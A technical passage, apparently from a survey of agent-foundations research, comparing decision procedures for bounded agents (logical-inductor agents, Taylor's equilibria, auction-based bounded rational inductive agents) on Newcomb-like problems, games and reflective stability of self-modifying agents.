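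The result is less definite if the predictor only asks the oracle whether the agent is more likely than not to one-box. Suppose the payoffs are still 10 for a full box and 1 for the transparent one, the agent nearly always one-boxes, and the box is nearly always full. One-boxing is stable if more than a tenth of the agent's rare two-boxings coincide with a forecast error that leaves the box empty, because two-boxing then looks worse. If the errors are independent of the agent's choices, two-boxing looks better, and always two-boxing in front of an empty box is stable. Taylor's definition allows sequences with either pattern of errors, so it allows both stable one-boxing and stable two-boxing, whereas LIEDT always learns to two-box against an equal-strength predictor.

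The prisoner's dilemma works similarly, because the players consult the same oracle and their choices can be correlated. Suppose that both players nearly always cooperate, and that a share $r$ of one player's rare defections coincides with a defection by the other. With the payoffs used earlier, defecting gives an expected payoff of $0.2r + (1-r) = 1 - 0.8r$, and cooperating gives about 0.6. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable when $r$ is above ½. Mutual defection is also stable, for instance when the rare deviations are independent. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, Spohn reached a similar conclusion through philosophical argument. He lets the players' actions be correlated in equilibrium and finds that joint cooperation is the best such equilibrium for both players.

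In chicken, a driver who swerves always gets 0.8. If all four combinations of moves have positive probability in equilibrium, each driver must be indifferent between swerving and going straight, so each gets 0.8 on average. This rules out the copy embedder's plan of swerving 90 per cent of the time, which would give each driver an average of 0.81.

Taylor left open whether the approach can be combined with logical inductors and whether some form of Troll Bridge defeats it.

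### Hypotheses that make promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) presents a framework without conditional probabilities. An agent faces a series of decision problems. In each, it picks an option, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and tries to maximize only that round's reward. The theory never defines the reward an untaken option would have given.

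Besides choosing an option, the agent estimates the reward it will get. It also has a list of *hypotheses*, which are programs that recommend an option on each round and promise a reward for taking it. A *bounded rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, meets two requirements:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates don't exceed its actual rewards on average.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many rounds, the agent must have evidence against it. The agent must have tested it by taking the option it recommends, and its *record* on those tests, the sum of reward minus promise, must fall without limit on the rounds where the agent rejects it.

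Together these requirements force the agent to take good advice. It can't ignore a hypothesis that promises more than the agent expects to get, unless it has seen that hypothesis break its promises. It also can't avoid testing hypotheses by raising its own estimates, because it would then overestimate its rewards. A finite number of bad results isn't enough to reject a hypothesis forever, since the hypothesis's record has to keep falling. The agent must therefore retest a rejected hypothesis infinitely often if that hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects.

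The promises also keep biased tests from misleading the agent. A BRIA compares each reward with what the hypothesis promised for that round, so a hypothesis that doesn't overpromise isn't penalized for being tested on a round where every option is poor. An agent that simply preferred the policy with the higher average reward could choose a bad policy over a good one if it tested the bad one on rounds with excellent options and the good one mostly on rounds where every option was poor.

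Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Every hypothesis has some wealth and bids either its promise or its whole wealth, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts that bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that breaks its promises becomes poor. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance on every round. One suitable allowance for hypothesis $i$ on round $n$ is

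$$\frac{1}{n\,i^2}.$$

The total amount each hypothesis receives grows without limit, so even one that has lost everything can eventually bid again. But the average amount given out per round goes to zero, and so does the agent's average overestimation.

### A repeated choice

In the *Simplified Adversarial Offer*, option $a_0$ gives a reward of ½. Option $a_1$ gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program chooses $a_0$ on this problem, and 0 if it chooses $a_1$. Even a deterministic agent that knows all logical truths cannot take the better option, because whichever option it takes, the other gives a higher reward.

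Suppose a BRIA with two hypotheses meets this offer on every round. The first hypothesis recommends $a_0$ and promises ½, and the second recommends $a_1$ and promises 1. The first always pays ½ and gets back the ½ it promised, so it can keep bidding ½ forever. The second has to save its allowance until it has more than ½. It then wins the auction, collects nothing and loses all its wealth.

Under the formula above, the second hypothesis receives $1/(4n)$ on round $n$. Its total grows like a quarter of the logarithm of $n$, so each test comes about seven times as late in the series as the one before, and the agent takes $a_1$ about seven times in a million rounds. The allowances of all hypotheses together add up to less than 24 over those rounds, and once the honest hypothesis is bidding, each choice of $a_1$ uses up at least ½. The agent therefore takes $a_1$ fewer than 50 times, however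 many hypotheses compete. With an $\varepsilon$ of 2 per cent, LIEDT would take it about 10,000 times in the same period through exploration alone.

### What the theorems guarantee

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, if the hypotheses all run within some time limit, the auction needs only slightly more time than that limit. The agent can't run within the limit itself, at least if it often has a real choice and estimates its reward at less than 1. If it did, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never take the recommended option, so it would never test that hypothesis.

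Two lower bounds have been proved for the average reward of a bounded rational inductive agent (BRIA). If one option on each round guarantees a reward of at least $L_t$, and some hypothesis can compute both the option and the amount, then the BRIA's long-run average reward is at least the average of the $L_t$. A scheme for extracting money therefore can't keep beating a BRIA that can safely decline each time. If an option's rewards are instead unpredictable for the agent but have a known average, the agent earns at least that average. For example, suppose a BRIA repeatedly chooses between a fixed sum and a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π. If the digits are as unpredictable as they seem, it learns to take the digit when the sum is below ½ and the sum when it is above ½.

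The first bound leads a BRIA to one-box in Newcomb's problem if one-boxing guarantees the prize. That guarantee requires the predictor to foresee the agent's tests as well as its usual choices. If the predictor failed to foresee a test, two-boxing could look profitable, as with LIEDT.

Oesterheld and colleagues use a variant of Newcomb's problem to explain why they don't judge an agent by its *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of the best option. If the agent one-boxes with probability $p$, one-boxing pays $¼ + p/2$ and two-boxing pays $p/4$ more. An agent that always one-boxes gets ¾ but would have got 1 by two-boxing, so its regret is ¼. An agent that always two-boxes gets ¼ and has no regret. An agent that minimized regret would therefore earn as little as possible. When a BRIA doesn't randomize, one-boxing always pays it ¾ and two-boxing ¼, so by the first bound it learns to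 one-box.

### Two bounded agents in a game

When two BRIAs play each other, they can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed move. Results like this, which allow a very wide range of outcomes, are called *folk theorems*. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 0.2 by defecting, so two BRIAs can settle very close to mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 0.6, whereas programs that minimize regret learn to defect.

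The proof constructs the two agents together. Suppose both cooperate on 96 per cent of rounds and reserve the other 4 per cent for tests. Each estimates a reward of 0.5, which is less than it gets. A hypothesis recommends defecting and promises 0.7. The agent tests this hypothesis only on rounds when the other player also defects, so each test earns 0.2 and the hypothesis's record falls by the shortfall of 0.5. The agent has then met the coverage requirement and can go on rejecting the advice.

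But the same tests would discredit a hypothesis that recommended cooperating and promised 0.55, even though cooperation brings 0.6 on most rounds. This can happen because the tests don't have to be representative to meet the coverage requirement. The theorem shows that BRIAs can cooperate, but not that two agents built separately would end up cooperating. They could also settle on a pattern that gives each of them only 0.21, though neither can average less than 0.2 in the long run.

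### How the two frameworks compare with LIEDT

LIEDT and the auction agent are both programs, although LIEDT is far too slow to run. The computation the auction needs depends on its hypotheses, so a designer could limit it by using a modest list of them. Taylor proves that her distributions exist but gives no procedure for finding one.

Taylor's agent is the only one that never explores. In the *scary door problem* from *A Rationality Condition*, red doors might conceal monsters that would destroy the universe, and the agent can find out only by opening one. Taylor's agent can leave the red doors shut and still reliably collect the 10 dollars, but if the doors are safe, it may never learn this. LIEDT opens red doors at a steady rate. A BRIA opens them less and less often, but it must keep opening them if some hypothesis keeps promising more for doing so than the agent expects to get otherwise.

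Unlike LIEDT, a BRIA has no separate exploration rule for a troll to punish, because every choice tests the hypothesis that won the auction. A troll could still blow up the bridge whenever the winning hypothesis relied on its allowance to bid.

None of the three designs reliably picks the best equilibrium when there are several. LIEDT's choice can depend on which logical inductor it uses. For Taylor's agents, the choice depends on the correlation between rare deviations, and for BRIAs, on when the tests take place. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that a logical inductor with pseudorandom exploration could be used to build a BRIA, which would make the two approaches more similar than they look. They leave open whether strengthening their requirements could ensure that an agent also has coherent beliefs.

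### Probabilistic logic and the choice of a fixed point

Three years before logical induction, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász used a fixed-point theorem to give a system beliefs about its own beliefs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive formal language can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then state the liar paradox.

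The loophole is to replace truth with probability and to allow a very small amount of uncertainty. Whenever a sentence's probability lies strictly between two fractions $a$ and $b$, the system must be certain that it does:

$$\text{if } a < \mathbb{P}(\phi) < b, \text{ then } \mathbb{P}\big(a < \mathbb{P}(\phi) < b\big) = 1.$$

Under this condition, the sentence that is true exactly when its own probability is below 80 per cent must have a probability of exactly 80 per cent. The system is certain that this probability lies between 79.9 and 80.1 per cent, and in any narrower range around 80, but it is never certain which side of 80 it falls on. A logical inductor approaches this state as it runs, while the 2013 proof shows only that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists.

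Many assignments meet the condition. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own probability is above ½. The system can consistently give it probability 1 and be certain that it is true, or give it probability 0 and be certain that it is false. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to analyse such "truth-teller" sentences with a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem.

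Richard Ngo has suggested, in work discussed in 2026, that this freedom could be the basis for a notion of choice. If an agent does whatever it expects to do, "I will stand up" is a truth-teller sentence. The agent can expect to stand or expect to stay seated, and either expectation will turn out to be correct. On this view, choosing an action means settling on one of the consistent sets of beliefs.

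If having a choice means being uncertain how one's own beliefs will develop, a logical inductor has less and less of a choice as its beliefs settle down. The 2013 system fits this idea better because it always keeps an infinitesimal uncertainty about itself.

So far the suggestion explains how several actions could be open to an agent, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer one of them. The condition on $\mathbb{P}$ doesn't involve utility, so an agent can satisfy it by expecting to take 5 dollars and then taking 5, or by expecting to take 10 and then taking 10.

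## Whether the agent would keep its own decision procedure

An agent is *reflectively stable* if it would not replace its decision procedure given the chance. Convergent behaviour is neither sufficient nor necessary for this. Against an equal-strength predictor in Newcomb's problem, LIEDT converges to taking both boxes, but if it knew about the problem in advance, it would pay a great deal to become a one-boxer first. The agent that meets a friend at one of two cafés may switch between them forever, so that its action probabilities never converge. Yet it nearly always finds its friend, so it has no reason to want a different procedure.

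### Setting up the question

In most models for logical inductors, the question of whether the agent would keep its own decision procedure has no answer, because $A_n$ makes one decision and cares only about $U_n$. As abramdemski notes, the rounds are not successive decisions by one agent with a lasting goal. The question makes sense only for an agent that makes several decisions in pursuit of the same utility and has at least one action that rewrites the program that makes its later decisions.

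abramdemski sets aside two uninteresting reasons for an agent to rewrite itself. Omega might offer a million dollars to any agent that deletes its decision theory, and almost any agent would accept. A program might also rewrite itself just to run faster.

Demski and colleagues make the first exclusion precise. In their formalism, every self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified. For example, a robot could pretend to work on its own circuits with a soldering iron. The real modification forces certain responses to certain observations. An agent that only pretends, and then chooses those same responses, behaves identically, so the two policies have the same *effective policy*. The fairness assumption is that policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Under this assumption, an environment may reward an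 agent for what it will do later, but not for modifying itself to do it.

### What an agent would pay to bind itself

Suppose LIEDT learns on Monday that it will face Newcomb's problem on Wednesday. On Tuesday the predictor will read the inductor's price for one-boxing and put a million dollars in the opaque box with probability equal to that price. The transparent box holds 1,000 dollars. The figures below are not in the literature, but they follow from the models already described.

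With an $\varepsilon$ of 2 per cent, an unmodified LIEDT one-boxes with probability 1 per cent. It expects 10,000 dollars from the opaque box and 990 from the transparent one, or 10,990 altogether. On Monday it could instead install a routine that will take one box on Wednesday whatever happens. The inductor would learn about the routine, the price of one-boxing would be close to 1 by Tuesday, and the agent would expect about 1,000,000 dollars. Both LIEDT and LICDT would therefore pay up to 989,010 dollars for the routine.

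By Wednesday the agent has already computed the price, so conditioning on an action doesn't change it. On Monday, Tuesday's price still depends on whether the agent installs the routine. This dependence still shows up when the agent installs the routine as an exploratory step, because the inductor receives that information before the predictor reads the price.

If the predictor had read the price on Sunday, the routine would only make the agent lose the contents of the transparent box. LIEDT therefore wouldn't turn itself into a fully updateless agent. It would choose a successor that would one-box against predictors that had not yet made their forecast and two-box against those that had.

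In XOR blackmail with a perfect predictor and a 1 per cent chance of termites, a policy of refusing to pay loses 990 dollars less on average than a policy of paying. Before any letter arrives, LIEDT would therefore spend up to 990 dollars to bind itself to refuse. The binding is useful only if the agent can't undo it, because after a letter arrives LIEDT would spend up to 999,000 dollars to do so. At that point, refusing means a loss of 1,000,000 dollars and paying means a loss of 1,000.

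In counterfactual mugging, agents using LIEDT, LICDT or asymptotic decision theory would each pay up to 450 dollars before the toss to make sure that they later hand over the 100 dollars. A policy-selection agent doesn't need to pay for this if its early state makes the choice before the inductor works out the coin's outcome.

Some philosophers don't regard this as a fault. Will MacAskill, whom abramdemski quotes in *Coherent Care*, holds that defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. On this view, theories of action and theories of policy answer different questions, and it is prudent to pay to bind oneself. abramdemski objects that an agent is a collection of decisions with a continuing purpose, so a theory of agents should explain how those decisions fit together. Self-modification also matters to designers for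 a practical reason, because if an agent will rewrite itself at the first opportunity, studying its original procedure may reveal little about what it will eventually do.

### Trusting later beliefs and trusting later choices

By the self-trust theorem for logical inductors, the agent defers to its later beliefs on questions of fact.

The agent can trust its later beliefs without trusting its later choices. In the Newcomb example, Monday's agent accepts everything that Wednesday's agent will believe, including that two-boxing will then bring 1,000 dollars more than one-boxing. It pays for the routine because it disapproves of how Wednesday's agent will act on those beliefs.

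A result showing that an agent approves of successors like itself is called a *tiling* result, because the design repeats from one version to the next like tiles. Researchers first looked for such results for agents that act only on proofs, where Löb's theorem is an obstacle. *Working through a small tiling result* gives an example in which a program counts as good if it takes a piece of chocolate and approves only good successors. The program needs a proof of fixed length that every later proof, however long, is trustworthy. If it had one, Löb's theorem would let it derive a contradiction from the case of a bot that refuses chocolate. The suggested fix is to prove a statement about each new successor as it appears.

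In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about his research plans, abramdemski says he has lost interest in this approach. He thinks results for agents that use probabilities can be strong enough, and that the solutions they need look less suspicious.

### The attempts of 2018

Eisenstat found a tiling result for logical inductors in a restricted setting. The agent's utility is a computable function of its whole infinite sequence of actions, so the inductor can estimate the value of any sequence by putting it into the function. In the limit, the agent doesn't expect to gain by handing its next $k$ choices to any efficient program, where $k$ is a fixed number. According to the write-up, one step of the proof still needs a rigorous check.

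The theorem applies only to rival programs that choose their actions without consulting the inductor's prices. Its utility function takes only actions as input, so it can't represent a forecast that changes with the agent's policy. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the Newcomb example, in which the agent has the most to gain by binding itself. The agent two-boxes in that example, although it learns to take the 10 dollars, cross Troll Bridge and refuse the blackmailer in the others.

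The number $k$ can't simply grow with $n$, because the proof establishes trust one step at a time and small doubts accumulate. The agent is like a swimmer who is sure that swimming on would lead to a distant island, but who stays on shore for fear of giving up partway.

Diffractor's *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (2018) looks only one step ahead. On each turn, a program outputs an action and the program that will act next. Diffractor asks when a program that maximizes expected utility will choose another maximizer as its successor, and makes four assumptions:

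- **Agreement between general and specific estimates.** The agent's expected utility for "I take whatever action I take" equals its expected utility for the specific action it is about to take.
- **Fairness.** An action and choice of successor are worth the same whether this agent or another program makes them.
- **Strategy stealing.** The future maximizer can compute what a rival program would do and can do the same.
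- **Conditional trust in the future.** On the supposition that the agent takes a given action, its current estimate equals its expectation of its later estimate.

Suppose the agent thinks some rival program would be a strictly better successor than a maximizer. By the third assumption, a future maximizer could compute the rival's next move and would have that move among its own options. Because it maximizes, it would judge its own choice to be at least as good as the rival's move. By the first two assumptions, this comparison between specific moves also holds between "the maximizer does whatever it does" and "the rival does whatever it does". By the fourth assumption, the present agent also judges the maximizer to be at least as good as the rival, which contradicts the supposition.

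The agent must be able to copy its rivals. Suppose, for example, that the environment rewards a complicated dance and the agent only partly remembers the steps. If another program can perform the dance, the agent can compute that program's next move and copy it. If it can't compute the move, it has a reason to turn itself into the other program.

The proof requires exact equalities, which logical inductors satisfy only in the limit, if at all. A commenter also disputed the fourth assumption, because an inductor may never become certain of a true sentence that its axioms leave undecided. Diffractor replied that the proof needs the assumption only for facts settled by the next turn, but later became less confident of it.

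Exploration also breaks the argument, because an exploring agent doesn't always take the best action. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and an exploration rate $\varepsilon$ of 2 per cent, LIEDT two-boxes on 1 per cent of rounds and averages 990,010 dollars. It would pay up to 9,990 dollars for a successor that always one-boxed. But without exploration, its conditional expectations for actions it doesn't take become unreliable, and the proof also relies on those expectations.

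The Evil problem, in which Omega keeps the money away from whichever box a particular procedure would choose, violates the fairness assumption. The targeted procedure finds the blank box empty whenever it takes it, but another program can take that box and find money. With the payoffs used earlier, the targeted agent would pay almost 500 dollars to become a program that always takes the blank box. Just copying that program's moves wouldn't help, because Omega would foresee this and move the money. Diffractor doesn't think a better design could remove this incentive. If Omega keeps simulating the old procedure after the agent has changed, the agent does get more money by replacing its procedure.

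The first assumption can fail for agents that calculate what they would have received from an action they did not take. When such an agent plays a matching game against a predictor that always beats it, it comes to expect ½ from each move, as the conventional causal agent does in Death in Damascus. But it expects 0 from "I make a move". An evidential agent expects 0 both from each move and from "I make a move".

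### A policy that imitates its rivals

For policy selection, abramdemski proposes an argument similar to strategy stealing. Suppose the inductor's early state chooses one policy for a series of decisions, and that policy later favors replacing itself with another that runs about as fast. It could instead look up the inductor's beliefs about what the other policy would do, and do that. He thinks someone could probably prove a consistency result this way, but he doesn't prove one. The result would probably need a limit on the running time of policies, because a policy can't reliably imitate one that is much slower than itself. It would also need a fairness condition, because imitation earns less than replacement in the Evil problem.

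He worries that the policy is fixed once chosen. It may be able to detect when another policy would do better, but nothing guarantees this. A more convincing agent would keep thinking about which policy to use and still approve of its later choices, and he doubts that policy selection can produce such an agent.

Choosing a fresh policy each round would bring the instability back. Suppose $f(n)$ is the base-2 logarithm of $n$, rounded down, and Omega always uses the same digit of π, which the inductor works out on day 25. The agent pays until round 33,554,431. After that, its "early" state already knows the digit, so it refuses on tails. If the agent cared about its winnings on all rounds, then on round 1,048,576 its day-20 state would value paying at 450 dollars per future round, and it would want to stop its later versions from choosing afresh. This calculation isn't in the literature, but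 it shows why abramdemski considers one policy for the whole series.

### Theorems for updateless agents

In 2025 Demski and colleagues published several tiling theorems for updateless decision theory and described them as "mathematical sketches". The simplest concerns UDT 1.1, which uses its prior to choose a whole policy at once. Every self-modifying policy has the same effective policy as some policy without self-modification. Under the fairness assumption the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

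The authors find this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in one calculation and never has to trust a later one. They want results consistent with the *Vingean principle* that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

UDT 1.0 is more suitable because it chooses its response to each observation separately. But it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button on each of two tries. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it is 90 per cent sure that it will press red on the other try, it expects $4.50 from red and $1 from green, so it presses red. It would do better to press green and modify itself to press green on the other try too. A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore has to exclude such cases.

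The main theorem considers modifications that each force a single response to one other observation. The proof has four steps:

1. By fairness, the modification is worth the same as its harmless twin combined with the forced response.
2. This is worth no more than the best available combination of an ordinary action now and any response to the other observation.
3. By an assumption called *faith in joint argmax*, the best combination is worth no more than acting now and leaving the other response to be whichever one belongs to the best combination.
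4. By a coordination assumption, that response is also the one the agent would choose separately. The agent knows its own decision rule, so it already expects to give this response, and supposing it adds nothing.

The modification is therefore no better than the best ordinary action.

The agent doesn't need to know which response it will give, but it must value that response at least as highly as it would if it knew what the response was. The authors compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They admit that this requirement almost violates the Vingean principle.

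The proof also requires beliefs about the agent's own expectations. Reflective oracles, which let a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself, could supply these beliefs. But in *Seeking Collaborators*, abramdemski argues that tiling results based on them would not solve the problem of trusting an unpredictable successor.

### The missing prior

For logical inductors, Demski and colleagues offer only a conjecture, partly because an inductor's early prices make a poor prior for an updateless agent. *Coherent Care* treats the need for a prior as a drawback of updateless theories in general. Causal and evidential decision theory require only the agent's present beliefs. The updateless choice has the best average result when the prior matches how often things happen in a particular problem, but a procedure that is optimal for one problem's prior may not be optimal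 for another's.

A bad prior would do less harm if the agent acted on new information whenever that was to its advantage. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses a biased coin and first shows the agent some practice tosses. Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars if the coin lands on one side and may reward it with 100 if it lands on the other. If Omega bases the reward on what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay unless the chance of the losing side is above 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the evidence and pay. UDT 1.1 makes the right choice in both versions using its original prior.

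To get similar behaviour from an inductor, we have to treat the results of its thinking as observations. Eisenstat's *Bayesian logical induction* does this by having the inductor assign probabilities to its possible future price lists. Its prices on day $n+1$ are then its day-$n$ prices conditioned on learning the new list, so an early state can serve as a prior over everything the inductor might later think. But these conditions also allow a useless solution in which the inductor assigns probability zero to any change in its prices. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would make a tiling theorem possible.

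*Open-minded updatelessness* is another response to the problem of a bad prior. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* says it lets an agent make some changes to the probabilities it uses to choose policies, without fully updating on the evidence. abramdemski defended it in 2024. It might let an agent keep thinking about its policy, but an agent that foresaw a change to these probabilities could have a reason to prevent it, as in the example with the digit of π.

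A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, attempts to extend the 2025 theorem to bounded rational inductive agents. It argues that an error in the "faith" assumption carries over to the conclusion without growing, so if the agent overrates modifying itself by at most 0.01 at that step, its final preference for modification is also at most 0.01. It also argues that these errors go to zero on average as the agent learns.

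Even if the proof is correct, it shows only that an average goes to zero. The agent could still clearly prefer to modify itself on occasional rounds, and one such round is enough for a permanent change. The proof also assumes that each combination of responses has the same average reward on every set of rounds that a fast program can pick out, including the rounds used for tests. Two bounded agents in a prisoner's dilemma can violate this assumption if they test defection only when the other player also defects. A predictor as strong as the agent can violate it too, because the reward for one-boxing depends on how often the agent has come to expect that it will one-box.
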